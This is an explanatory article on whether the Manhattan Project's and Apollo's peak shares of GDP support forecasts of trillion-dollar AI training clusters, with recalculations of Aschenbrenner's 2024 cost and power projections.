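# Manhattan Project and Apollo shares of GDP in arguments for trillion-dollar AI training clusters

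## The argument and the quantities it compares

Companies train large AI models on training clusters, each made up of thousands of specialized chips that work together as one machine. The largest clusters have become much more expensive each year, and some forecasters expect a single one to cost a trillion dollars. They argue that spending this much is feasible by pointing to two US government programs: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon. Each took a noticeable share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year.

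The simplest form of the argument is that AI training costs are rising fast, and that a trillion-dollar cluster is affordable because the United States has devoted a noticeable share of its GDP to single projects before. The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he forecast a cluster of that price by about 2030 and noted that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had each reached 0.4 percent of GDP in their peak years.

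The claim about rising costs rests on *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that the hardware cost of the leading machines grew by a factor of 1.9 a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, costs rise about 25-fold in five years. The paper cites a growth factor of 2.4 a year for the whole cost of training a model, which has grown faster because training runs have become longer and research staff account for a growing share of the cost.

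To apply the historical share to AI, one multiplies it by today's GDP and compares the result with the price of AI. A share of 0.4 percent came to roughly $100 billion a year in 2024. Making sure that both figures measure the same kind of thing is harder than the arithmetic.

### The two projects

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime program, led by the United States with British and Canadian help, to build an atomic bomb. It ran from 1942 to 1946 under the Army Corps of Engineers. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium, and a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. More than 80 percent of the money went into building and running the plants that made the nuclear material. The federal government paid for the project. Early research drew on President Roosevelt's discretionary funds, as Alex Wellerstein recounts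 in the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, and later a small group of politicians approved more money while keeping their colleagues quiet. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) gives a total of $2.2 billion in dollars of the time. The original estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million.

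Apollo was the program by NASA, the US space agency, to land people on the Moon and bring them home. Preliminary work began in 1960, and Congress decided to fund the program in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space. The first landing was in July 1969 and the sixth and last in December 1972. The federal government also paid for Apollo, but through NASA's public budget. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts spending between 1960 and 1973 at $25.8 billion, not adjusted for inflation. Of this, $9.4 billion went to rockets and $8.1 billion to spacecraft, and most of the rest went to ground facilities, salaries and overhead. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing, and NASA requested no further Apollo funding for the 1974 fiscal year.

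### Money and computing power

A project's GDP share is its spending in a year divided by the country's GDP that year. Its peak-year share is its GDP share in the year its spending was highest.

Forecasters use shares of GDP because a dollar amount from 1944 or 1966 means little to a reader today. Adjusting for inflation is also common, but can give a very different figure. In data that Casey Dreier compiled for The Planetary Society, the whole American lunar effort (Apollo, the earlier Gemini flights and the robotic probes) cost $28 billion in original dollars, or $326 billion in 2024 prices. An effort that took up the same share of the economy in 2020 as this one did in the 1960s would have cost $717 billion. That figure is higher because the economy has grown in real terms, so the same share of it is now a larger sum even after adjusting for inflation. Someone who speaks of "an Apollo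 program in today's money" could mean either figure.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends in a period on assets that last for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. It excludes wages and electricity bills. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon planned $200 billion of capex for 2026. The biggest spenders on AI are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run computing at the largest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta. Some counts add Oracle, and market researchers may use a much longer list. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* covers 21 firms, though Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 58 percent of the capacity. The name comes from the "hyperscale" data center, which the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) defines as having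 at least 5,000 servers and a power draw above 100 megawatts, roughly the electricity use of 80,000 American households.

Hyperscalers report their capex worldwide, and the total includes spending unrelated to AI, so dividing it by American GDP only approximates the share of GDP spent on AI. To account for the spending abroad, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, treats about 70 percent of hyperscaler capex as American.

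A training cluster is the set of connected chips, with their buildings and power, on which a company trains one AI model. Pilz and colleagues also require the whole system to be on one continuous campus. "Data center site" is a looser term because, as Epoch AI notes, the buildings on a site may not share a network. The largest site therefore may not contain the largest cluster.

A cluster's estimated cost also depends on what the estimate includes. People often quote the cost of a training run as the rent for the chips over a few months. *Situational Awareness* instead uses the much higher cost of building the cluster, arguing that nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months. Pilz and colleagues count the chips and other computing hardware but leave out construction and power generation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes the buildings, cooling and electrical equipment,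 labor and land, and arrives at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $12 billion for things other than servers and networks. Two estimates for the same cluster can therefore differ by a third or more solely because they include different things.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts state the size of a cluster in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that came into wide use in 2023. To convert, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the operations each can perform per second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI training, and divides by the H100's figure of about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup>. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100 by this measure, so a cluster of 1.5 million Trainium2 chips is about a million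 H100-equivalents. Converting a forecast from H100-equivalents to dollars requires an assumption about price-performance, the amount of computation that a dollar of hardware buys. If price-performance doubles, a cluster of the same capacity costs half as much.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so an increase from $1 billion to $1 trillion is three orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold. AI forecasters often add and subtract orders of magnitude instead of multiplying. They also use fractions, such as half an order of magnitude, which is the square root of ten, or about 3.2 times. At the growth rate that Pilz and colleagues found, hardware costs rise by one order of magnitude in a little over three and a half years.

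### A yearly flow and a total cost

GDP measures output over a period, normally a year, while the total cost of a project accumulates over all the years the work lasts. Much confusion comes from dividing that total by a single year's GDP.

Suppose a country with a constant GDP of $1,000 billion a year builds a dam for $50 billion over five years, spending $4 billion, $8 billion, $20 billion, $12 billion and $6 billion. The dam's average share of GDP is 1 percent, its peak-year share is 2 percent, and its cumulative cost is 5 percent of one year's GDP. All three figures are correct, but if a newspaper compares the 5 percent with another project's peak-year share of 2 percent, the dam will look two and a half times as large as a project with the same peak-year share.

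How much bigger Apollo was than the Manhattan Project depends on the period over which they are compared. In 2008 dollars, Stine puts the total cost of the Manhattan Project at $22 billion over five fiscal years and that of Apollo at $98 billion over fourteen. Apollo cost more than four times as much in total but less than twice as much in an average year ($7 billion against $4 billion), and the two programs' peak-year shares of GDP were about equal.

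Comparisons between AI and past projects often mix annual and cumulative figures. investingLive's *AI infrastructure spending is the largest non-war project in human history* (2026) compares AI spending in 2026 alone, which it estimates at $900 billion to $1.3 trillion, with the cost of Apollo over fourteen years, and finds AI about four times larger. Situational Awareness also uses both kinds of figure. It gives peak-year shares of GDP for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but a cumulative share of about 40 percent for British railway investment from 1841 to 1850. The essay labels the railway figure as cumulative, but a hurried reader could still think it was a hundred times the Manhattan Project's share. Spread over the decade, railway investment was about 4 percent of GDP a year, or ten times the Manhattan Project's peak-year share.

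The trillion dollars is also a total cost. The cluster's share of GDP in any one year depends on how long its builders take to pay for it, and the phrase "trillion-dollar cluster" doesn't specify that period.

### One cluster and all AI investment

In the same essay, Aschenbrenner uses $1 trillion both for the total yearly AI investment he expected by 2027 and for the price of a single training cluster at the end of the decade. He compares the Manhattan and Apollo shares of GDP with the yearly total, then says that the single cluster "seems on the table" as well.

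Total AI investment in any given year is necessarily larger than spending on a single training cluster, because several companies build clusters at once and each needs chips for more than training. Developers also use chips for research and to run finished models for customers (inference), as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* describes. Inference can take most of a company's chips. According to *Situational Awareness*, Meta had bought 350,000 H100s in 2024, of which only about 45,000 were in its largest training clusters.

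In the example country with a GDP of $1,000 billion, five companies each spend $4 billion on AI in a year. Each puts half into equipment for serving customers and half into a training cluster, which it finishes within the year. Total AI investment is $20 billion, or 2 percent of GDP, and the largest cluster costs $2 billion, or 0.2 percent. If five more companies do the same, AI investment doubles to 4 percent of GDP, but the largest cluster is no larger than before. If the original five instead pooled their training money, they could build a $10 billion cluster without raising total investment.

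Neither quantity is clearly the right one to compare with the Manhattan Project. The project had one owner and one goal, so it resembles a single cluster more than an industry of competing firms. But it also funded a laboratory and competing methods of making bomb material, at sites thousands of kilometers apart, and in that respect it is more like one AI company's total spending. A government program that took over the chips of several companies would resemble the project even more closely.

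### What a historical share is for

An argument about AI can use a historical share of GDP as a ceiling on spending, as a precedent for it, or as a way to set a budget.

A spending ceiling is the most that a forecaster assumes anyone would pay for one AI project. Forecasters who extend a trend of rising costs need one, because a cost that doubles every year will eventually exceed the whole economy. Spending follows the trend until it reaches the chosen share of GDP, then grows only as fast as GDP. Progress that depends on ever larger clusters then slows, so a lower ceiling tends to delay the forecast arrival of advanced AI.

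When the share serves as a precedent, the claim is more modest, that spending on this scale is possible because a country has already spent this much on one undertaking. The precedent doesn't set an upper limit on future spending. Situational Awareness uses the share this way, placing the Manhattan Project and Apollo in a reference class, a set of past cases for judging a new one, with railways, telecom networks and wartime borrowing. It concludes that spending $1 trillion a year on AI would be dramatic but "would not be unprecedented".

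An argument can use the share of GDP to set a budget. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) define such a project partly as one whose investment in computing reaches a similar fraction of GDP to the Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak. They multiply that share by current GDP, treat the result as money available every year, and calculate how large a training run it could pay for. They say they are not predicting that a government will do this. The share is an assumption about how much money is available, and the interesting results concern chips and power plants.

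The same number can lead to three different answers. Suppose the most expensive project in the history of a country with a GDP of $1,000 billion took 1 percent of GDP in its peak year, and somebody now forecasts that a company there will spend $15 billion on a cluster in a single year. As a ceiling, the 1 percent rules out the forecast. As a precedent, it makes the first $10 billion easier to believe but doesn't support the remaining $5 billion. As a budget, it limits the builders to $10 billion and a smaller cluster. Each use also depends on different evidence. A single AI project that took more than 1 percent of GDP would disprove the ceiling, while the precedent is weaker if the earlier project differed in an important way, such as being built in wartime or paid for by a government. How realistic the budget is depends on how likely somebody is to adopt it.

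## How the 2024 forecast reached a trillion dollars

Aschenbrenner reached the trillion-dollar figure by starting with the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-4, assuming that the largest clusters would keep growing as fast as training compute had grown, and estimating what the resulting cluster would cost. He brought in the Manhattan Project and Apollo only afterwards, to argue that such spending was possible. The calculation takes only a few lines to redo, and the answer depends heavily on how fast chips get cheaper.

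### From the GPT-4 cluster to 100 gigawatts

The growth rate comes from *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of Aschenbrenner's series. Using Epoch AI's estimates, he found that training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, had grown about tenfold every two years for a decade and a half. Situational Awareness extends the trend from 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. The last column of the table below recalculates each cost from a price of $50,000 per H100-equivalent, with price-performance improving by 35 percent a year after 2024.

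| Year | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost in the forecast | Recalculated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | $500 million | $500 million |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | billions | $5 billion |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 gigawatt | tens of billions | $27 billion |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 gigawatts | hundreds of billions | $150 billion |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 gigawatts | $1 trillion or more | $830 billion |

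The first row starts from public estimates that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip that came before the H100. One H100 does the work of two or three A100s, so this is roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Aschenbrenner reached $500 million in two ways. The first was to rent 25,000 A100s at $1 an hour for two to three years, which costs between $440 million and $660 million. The second was to buy 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, for $250 million, and double that to cover the building, cooling, networking, power and maintenance, since chips are about half the cost of a cluster. Dividing the second total by 10,000 gives the $50,000 per unit.

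He based his power estimate on the H100, which draws 700 watts by itself. Cooling, networking and storage bring this to about 1,400 watts, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. He used 1,000 watts in every row to allow for some efficiency gains. A 100-gigawatt cluster running all year would use 876 terawatt-hours, about a fifth of what American power plants generate.

This trend can't be applied directly to the number of chips, because training compute also rises without a larger cluster when a run lasts longer or each chip does more work. Epoch AI accounted for this in its August 2024 study of whether AI scaling could continue through 2030. It projected the same 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4, but estimated that the run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of Aschenbrenner's number. It expected runs to last about three times as long as the one for Llama 3.1, Meta's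 largest model at the time, and developers to switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles a chip's output. With more efficient chips as well, the run would draw about 6 gigawatts.

At Aschenbrenner's own prices, 20 million units would cost around $165 billion in 2030. A developer could therefore keep up with the historical trend in training compute without building anything close to a trillion-dollar cluster. Aschenbrenner would answer, correctly, that besides the flagship run a developer needs chips for experiments, failed runs and other models, but those uses would have to account for a sixfold difference in cost.

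He was also more cautious about dates than the table suggests. In the opening chapter of Situational Awareness, he called a cluster costing tens of billions "very likely" by the end of 2027 and one above $100 billion only "plausible" by then. He gave no probability for the trillion-dollar cluster. He thought $100 billion or less would probably be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that could fully do the job of an AI researcher. The trillion-dollar cluster was for progress after AGI, or for reaching AGI if that proved harder than he expected.

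The growth rate has held up so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single data center doubled every seven months after August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth per year.

### The price of 100 million chips

At $50,000 each, 100 million H100-equivalents would cost $5 trillion. For the cost to fall to $1 trillion, price-performance has to improve fivefold by 2030, and Situational Awareness suggests that about 35 percent a year would be enough. The result depends on when the improvement starts. If it starts in 2024, when Aschenbrenner was writing, price-performance improves sixfold in six years and the cluster costs about $0.8 trillion. If it starts in 2022, the date of the first row, price-performance improves elevenfold in eight years and the cluster costs about $0.45 trillion.

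Neither figure is quite the "$1T+" in his table, though the first is close enough for what he called a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

His own evidence pointed to slower improvement than 35 percent a year. He read Epoch AI's data as showing less than a tenfold gain in price-performance over the previous decade, which is at most 26 percent a year, and he expected progress to slow because chip designers had already specialized their products for AI. At 26 percent a year from 2024, the cluster costs about $1.3 trillion. Epoch AI assumed faster improvement, with price-performance doubling every two years, which puts the cost of the same cluster at about $625 billion. Reasonable people using similar data in 2024 could therefore have disagreed about the price by a factor of two, even if they agreed on the number of chips.

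Aschenbrenner listed other reasons for doubt. Competition might reduce Nvidia's margins, or a shortage might raise prices, and companies would have to pay for new power plants upfront instead of drawing on old ones. He thought a trillion dollars could plausibly buy about three times as much computing power as he had assumed, or about 300 million H100-equivalents.

The dollars and the gigawatts are harder to reconcile. The cost per gigawatt falls from $50 billion for the GPT-4 cluster in the first row to $10 billion for the 2030 cluster. It falls this far because chips in the table get cheaper but not more energy-efficient. In practice, both price and efficiency improve. Epoch AI estimated that energy efficiency doubles every three years, so that by 2030 a dollar's worth of chips would draw about twice as much power as in 2024. On that basis, a gigawatt would cost about $25 billion, and a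 trillion dollars would buy a 40-gigawatt cluster. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a later essay on the economics of data centers, likewise puts the cost of 100 gigawatts at "many trillions of dollars". That much capacity would cost $3.8 trillion at the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI uses for current data centers.

A trillion-dollar cluster would therefore probably need much less than 100 gigawatts, which weakens some of the objections about electricity.

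### The forecast for all AI investment

Situational Awareness has a second table, for worldwide investment in AI computing. Aschenbrenner expected this investment to double every year. He expected the largest cluster to grow faster because he thought a few leading developers would come to hold a larger share of the world's chips. TSMC, in the last column, is the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the chips.

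| Year | AI investment | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Power, as a share of US electricity production | Share of TSMC's 2024 leading-edge output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | hundreds of millions | 100% | 400% |

The starting figure is based mainly on Nvidia's data center sales, which were approaching $100 billion a year, with rival chips and the buildings to house the hardware added. The forecast reaches $1 trillion in 2027 by doubling its 2026 figure of $500 billion. The electricity column only gives a sense of scale, since many of the data centers would be in other countries.

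In this forecast, the largest cluster takes a small share of each year's total investment, about 3 percent in 2024 and 10 percent in 2030 using the recalculated costs. If total investment reached only $2 trillion in 2030, a trillion-dollar cluster would take half of it. That industry would be very different from the one Aschenbrenner described, in which several companies build giant clusters at once.

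He supported the trajectory with arguments about revenue, power and chips. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reportedly doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion between August 2023 and February 2024. He reasoned that if AI revenue kept doubling every six months, a company such as Google or Microsoft might earn $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026. (At that rate, $2 billion in February 2024 would reach $100 billion in December 2026.) As a check, he imagined a third of Microsoft Office's 350 million paying subscribers spending $100 a month on an AI add-on, which comes to $140 billion a year. He thought that with such income, the largest technology companies would each invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Beyond that point, the argument depends on AGI or something near it, because the money would have to come from the tens of trillions of dollars that employers worldwide pay white-collar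 workers.

He considered power the tightest constraint and proposed using natural gas to supply it. The gas fields around Pennsylvania already produced enough to generate almost 150 gigawatts continuously. Supplying another 100 gigawatts would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in ten months. The power plants would cost about $100 billion and take around two years to build, although he expected enough turbines to be harder to get than the gas.

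He was less worried about chips. He estimated that TSMC could process about 400,000 advanced wafers a month, each yielding roughly 35 H100s. If every wafer went to the trillion-dollar cluster, the resulting 168 million chips a year would be more than it needs. His forecast for the whole industry would require dozens of new chip factories at about $20 billion each, and the full expansion, including memory and packaging, could cost over $1 trillion. Epoch AI's study is broadly consistent with his view on chips. Its median estimate was that one developer could have 100 million H100-equivalents for training in 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

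### What the precedents are for

Aschenbrenner used historical cases to defend his forecast of $1 trillion a year by 2027, which he admitted "seems outrageous" and put at about 3 percent of GDP. Situational Awareness gives the cases in different units, so the last column of this table converts them to yearly shares of GDP where possible.

| Precedent | Figure in the essay | Share of GDP per year |
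|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project and Apollo | 0.4% of GDP in peak years | 0.4% |
| Telecom networks, 1996–2001 | nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars | about 0.6% of US GDP in 2024 |
| British railways, 1841–1850 | 40% of GDP, cumulative | 4% |
| Green transition | "many trillions" | not given |
| China's total investment | over 40% of GDP for two decades | over 40% |
| US borrowing in the Second World War | over 60% of GDP, cumulative | about 15% over four years |

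The Manhattan Project and Apollo cost the equivalent of about $100 billion a year, a tenth of what the forecast requires. Aschenbrenner himself called that figure "surprisingly small". The telecom boom was also too small, so the claim about $1 trillion a year has to rest on the railways, wartime borrowing and China.

Of these, the railways are the closest match, because private investors put somewhat more than 3 percent of GDP a year into one new technology in peacetime. Wartime borrowing shows how much a government can raise in an emergency, but much of that money went to soldiers' pay, fuel and ammunition, and no company could borrow on those terms. China's figure covers all investment, including housing, roads and ordinary factories. It is better evidence for Aschenbrenner's claim, in a footnote, that AI investment could pass $10 trillion a year if AGI sped up economic growth, since fast-growing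 countries often invest a large share of their output.

The list also contains only things that people built or paid for. A reference class for judging forecasts should include large projects that were proposed but never finished. Kahn (2024) brought up one such project, the Strategic Defense Initiative, in *Is Microsoft’s $100 billion ‘Stargate’ OpenAI supercomputer AI’s ‘Star Wars’ moment?* President Reagan announced this space-based missile shield in 1983, when most of the technology didn't exist. Estimates of its cost over the first decade ran from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the government eventually scrapped it.

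The two government programs are a more useful comparison for the single cluster. If the builders paid the $1 trillion over three years, they would spend $333 billion a year, which is about 1 percent of GDP and roughly two and a half to three times the peak-year share of either program. To stay within 0.4 percent, they would have to spread the payments over about nine years, and the first chips would be obsolete long before the last ones arrived. If the cluster cost $0.45 trillion, the low end of the recalculation, three years of payments would come to about 0.5 percent of GDP a year, which is close to the programs' peak share. A $150 billion cluster like the one in the 2028 row would be well below that share. The Manhattan Project and Apollo are good precedents for a cluster costing $100 billion or $200 billion, but for a trillion-dollar cluster they support perhaps a third to a half of the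 spending.

Later writers have sometimes confused the cost of one cluster with total AI spending. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats the 0.4 percent figure alongside Stargate, the $500 billion data center project that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. It then says Aschenbrenner thought AGI would need $1 trillion a year, but that was his forecast for all AI spending. He expected AGI to need a cluster costing a tenth as much or less.

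Aschenbrenner also used GDP to argue that cluster spending would reach a limit. In an addendum to the opening chapter of Situational Awareness, he wrote that clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion were "basically the feasible limit", given what large companies could afford and the size of the economy. After that, he expected spending to grow with GDP, at about 2 percent a year. In another chapter, he used historical precedents to argue that the same trillion dollars was affordable.

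### Other projections and the first objections

In March 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a $100 billion supercomputer called Stargate for 2028. This was a different project from the later one of the same name. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024), it was to be the last of five phases, and the cost came from two unnamed people, one who had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and one who had seen some of Microsoft's initial estimates. Aschenbrenner cited the report as a sign that his 2028 row was on track, although $100 billion is at the bottom of that row's "$100s of billions".

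Kahn pointed out that $100 billion was more than three times Microsoft's capital spending in 2023 and twice what the company was on pace to spend in 2024. This compares the project's total cost with a single year's spending. Spread over the four years to 2028, the project would have cost the equivalent of about half of Microsoft's 2024 capital spending each year, a heavy but possible commitment for one machine.

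A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had reported that Altman wanted to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would have used the money to build chip factories together. Another article in Fortune (2024) noted that $7 trillion was more than the US federal budget and 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023. It was also about a quarter of US GDP. The money was meant to supply an industry with chips over an unstated number of years, so it is more comparable to the forecast of total investment than to the cost of a single cluster.

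The chipmaker AMD gave a more conventional forecast. Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Debuts Nvidia Chip Rival, Gives Eye-Popping Forecast* (2023) reported that AMD expected the market for AI chips to pass $400 billion within four years, more than double its estimate from that August. Aschenbrenner added the other half of a data center's cost to get over $700 billion for 2027, which he called "pretty close" to his own $1 trillion. AMD has since raised its forecasts, but they also cover more products. CRN Asia's *AMD sees ‘very clear path’ to double-digit share* explains that in 2025 AMD moved from forecasting $500 billion for AI accelerator chips to forecasting a market of over $1 trillion by 2030 for its data center products in general. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) forecasts roughly $2 trillion for 2030, but this includes chips for personal computers too.

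Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objected to Altman's figure. In Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Tech Advances Will Keep AI Cost in Check* (2024), he said that chips would keep getting faster, so the world would need fewer of them than a simple extrapolation implied. He expected the world's stock of data centers to grow from $1 trillion to $2 trillion in four or five years. Aschenbrenner's table already allows for faster chips, but it still reaches a trillion dollars for one cluster because he assumed that developers would want far more computation as it got cheaper. Huang's objection is strongest if demand for computation has a limit.

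Others doubted that the spending would pay off. Kahn reported that some skeptics thought only AGI could justify spending $100 billion on one data center, and that AGI would not arrive within a decade. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the plan "the second worst AI investment in history", after self-driving cars. Aschenbrenner replied that every tenfold increase in spending had so far paid for itself. But he had few such increases to cite, and his main example was that a few billion dollars of yearly revenue would cover a $500 million cluster.

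Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, treated the same question as open. He estimated that each generation of GPT cost about 30 times as much to train as the last, which meant $75 billion for GPT-6 and $2 trillion for GPT-7. Investors would keep funding larger models only if each one earned enough or made the next one cheap enough. Otherwise, the larger models would arrive decades later, as chips gradually became more plentiful. His condition for continued funding is probably the clearest statement of what the trillion-dollar forecast assumes. A share of GDP shows only whether a country could pay for the next cluster, not whether investors would want to.

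Electricity drew the most specific criticism. An essay in Nautilus argued that Aschenbrenner had underestimated the limits on energy and data, and that a 10-gigawatt cluster in 2028 would require building about ten ordinary power plants. *The AI guys meet national security*, a response from June 2024, accused him of dismissing permits, environmental approval and antitrust law. He had discussed permits and climate commitments, and called the barriers "entirely self-made", but he argued that the government should remove them without showing that it would.

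The delays that followed had more to do with equipment. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 retrospective, his view that power would be the main constraint became the industry consensus, but waiting times for large gas turbines reached six years, whereas he had allowed two years for building a plant. Money can only partly fix this. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* puts power generation at about 7 percent of a data center's cost, so developers could pay double for turbines with little effect on the total, but manufacturers would still need time to expand.

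Epoch AI estimated in August 2024 that one campus could probably get between 1 and 5 gigawatts by 2030, and that a developer linking data centers across the country could get between 2 and 45. A 40-gigawatt cluster would fit only near the top of the second range, and only if developers could train one model across many distant sites, which Epoch AI thought was technically feasible. Aschenbrenner had called whether this could be done a key uncertainty, since finding power in a hundred places is much easier than finding it all in one. On these estimates, a trillion-dollar cluster on a single campus could not get enough electricity by 2030, whatever share of GDP a country was willing to spend.

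## What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost as a share of GDP

The figure of 0.4 percent of GDP for both projects appears in a table that Stine compiled for Congress in 2009, when some lawmakers wanted an energy research program on the same scale.

| | Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | Apollo, 1960–1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Fiscal years | 5 | 14 |
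| Average per year in 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Peak-year share of federal outlays | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak-year share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Federal outlays are everything the federal government pays out in a year. The table also covers federal research on energy technology from 1974 to 2008. This research cost $118 billion in total, more than Apollo, but took only 0.1 percent of GDP in its peak year, far below Apollo's peak share.

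Stine charted the yearly spending without printing the underlying numbers, so anyone checking the percentages has to recalculate them from other figures. Those figures support both percentages, but a note under the table almost certainly gives the wrong peak year for the Manhattan Project.

### Rebuilding the two peaks

Apollo received $3.0 billion in fiscal 1966, or 0.37 percent of American GDP for calendar 1966, which was $815 billion. The fiscal year ran from July 1965 to June 1966, when the economy was slightly smaller, so using GDP for those months gives a share between 0.38 and 0.39 percent, which still rounds to 0.4.

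The Manhattan Project's peak annual spending has to be worked out from the two percentages in the table. GDP was about $225 billion in 1944, and 0.4 percent of that is $0.9 billion. Federal outlays were about $91 billion in fiscal 1944, and 1.0 percent of that is also $0.9 billion. A peak of about $0.9 billion means that about 40 percent of the project's total cost fell in a single year.

Stine's figures for the Manhattan Project's peak year, 1 percent of federal outlays and 0.4 percent of GDP, agree only if the year is 1944. The note under Stine's table gives the year as 1946, but by then the war was over and federal outlays had fallen to about $55 billion. One percent of that would be $0.55 billion, or 0.24 percent of GDP. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* also names 1944 as the year of highest spending, and Statista's *Manhattan Project monthly expenditure* puts the peak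 in the middle of that year. By their totals, the project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945 and $2.19 billion by the end of 1946, so it spent only about $0.3 billion in 1946, or 0.13 percent of GDP.

Apollo took more than twice as large a share of the federal budget as the Manhattan Project had, although the two took about the same share of GDP. This is because federal spending was more than 40 percent of GDP in 1944 and less than 20 percent in 1966. Only the share of GDP can be compared with a private company's spending, since a company doesn't draw on the federal budget.

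### Apollo or all of NASA

Published figures for Apollo's peak run from 0.4 to 0.8 percent of GDP, mostly because some writers count only the Apollo program and others count all of NASA. Stine puts NASA's total funding in fiscal 1966 at $4.5 billion, 1.5 times the funding for Apollo alone. Carey (2018) divided that total by the GDP of $815 billion and got about 0.5 percent (0.55 before rounding) in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, an analysis of how long AI experiments could keep growing.

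Even $4.5 billion is low for the whole agency. NASA paid out about $5.9 billion in fiscal 1966, a little over 4 percent of all federal outlays, according to the Office of Management and Budget's official data. That is 0.73 percent of GDP for calendar 1966 and 0.76 percent for the fiscal year, which explains the figures of 0.7 to 0.8 percent. The $4.5 billion figure appears to leave out NASA's accounts for construction and staff. Outlays also include payments made in 1966 on contracts that Congress had funded earlier.

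The figures for Apollo itself show a similar gap. Stine's total of $19.4 billion in original dollars comes from NASA's list of appropriations for the program. The Planetary Society's total of $25.8 billion is a third higher and includes ground facilities, salaries and overhead. If those costs were spread over the years like the rest, Apollo's full cost in 1966 was about $4 billion, or 0.5 percent of GDP. This estimate is rough because NASA built many of the facilities before 1966, but it suggests that 0.4 percent is low for Apollo, especially when compared with estimates for AI clusters that include the buildings.

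The closest match for one training cluster is Apollo with its facilities, at 0.4 to 0.5 percent of GDP. NASA's total outlays, at 0.7 to 0.8 percent, are closer to a company's total investment because they also paid for weather satellites, planetary probes and aircraft research. Comparing one cluster with all of NASA makes the precedent look almost twice as large as it was.

The Manhattan Project's cost also depends on what is counted. The usual total covers the plants, laboratories and raw materials, but not the bombers. Brookings leaves out $76 million (in 1996 dollars) that the Army Air Forces spent on modifying 46 B-29s and training their crews, which would hardly change the total. Including the production cost of the aircraft would raise it substantially. A rough estimate in the discussion under Wellerstein (2013), *The price of the Manhattan Project*, puts that cost at $2.5 billion for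 all 3,970 B-29s, more than the bomb cost. Most of them flew ordinary bombing missions, which is a good reason to leave them out, but someone who wanted a larger precedent could argue for including part of the cost.

### How much of it was construction

Companies report AI spending mainly as capital expenditure, so it helps to know how much of each historical project's cost was capital expenditure. Wellerstein's breakdown of the Manhattan Project's costs through 1945 comes from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, which splits each site's costs into "plant" and "operations".

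| Site or item | Cost through 1945 | Plant share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 74% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 87% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 20% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 50% |
| Research and development | $70 million | 91% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 59% |
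| Total | $1,890 million | 73% |

Hewlett and Anderson didn't define "plant" and "operations", but Wellerstein guesses that plant means construction and other one-off purchases, while operations means wages, electricity and other daily costs. If so, close to three-quarters of the money was something like capital expenditure. Applying that fraction to 1944, the peak year, gives about 0.3 percent of GDP, though the true figure may be higher or lower because nobody seems to know what each site spent each year.

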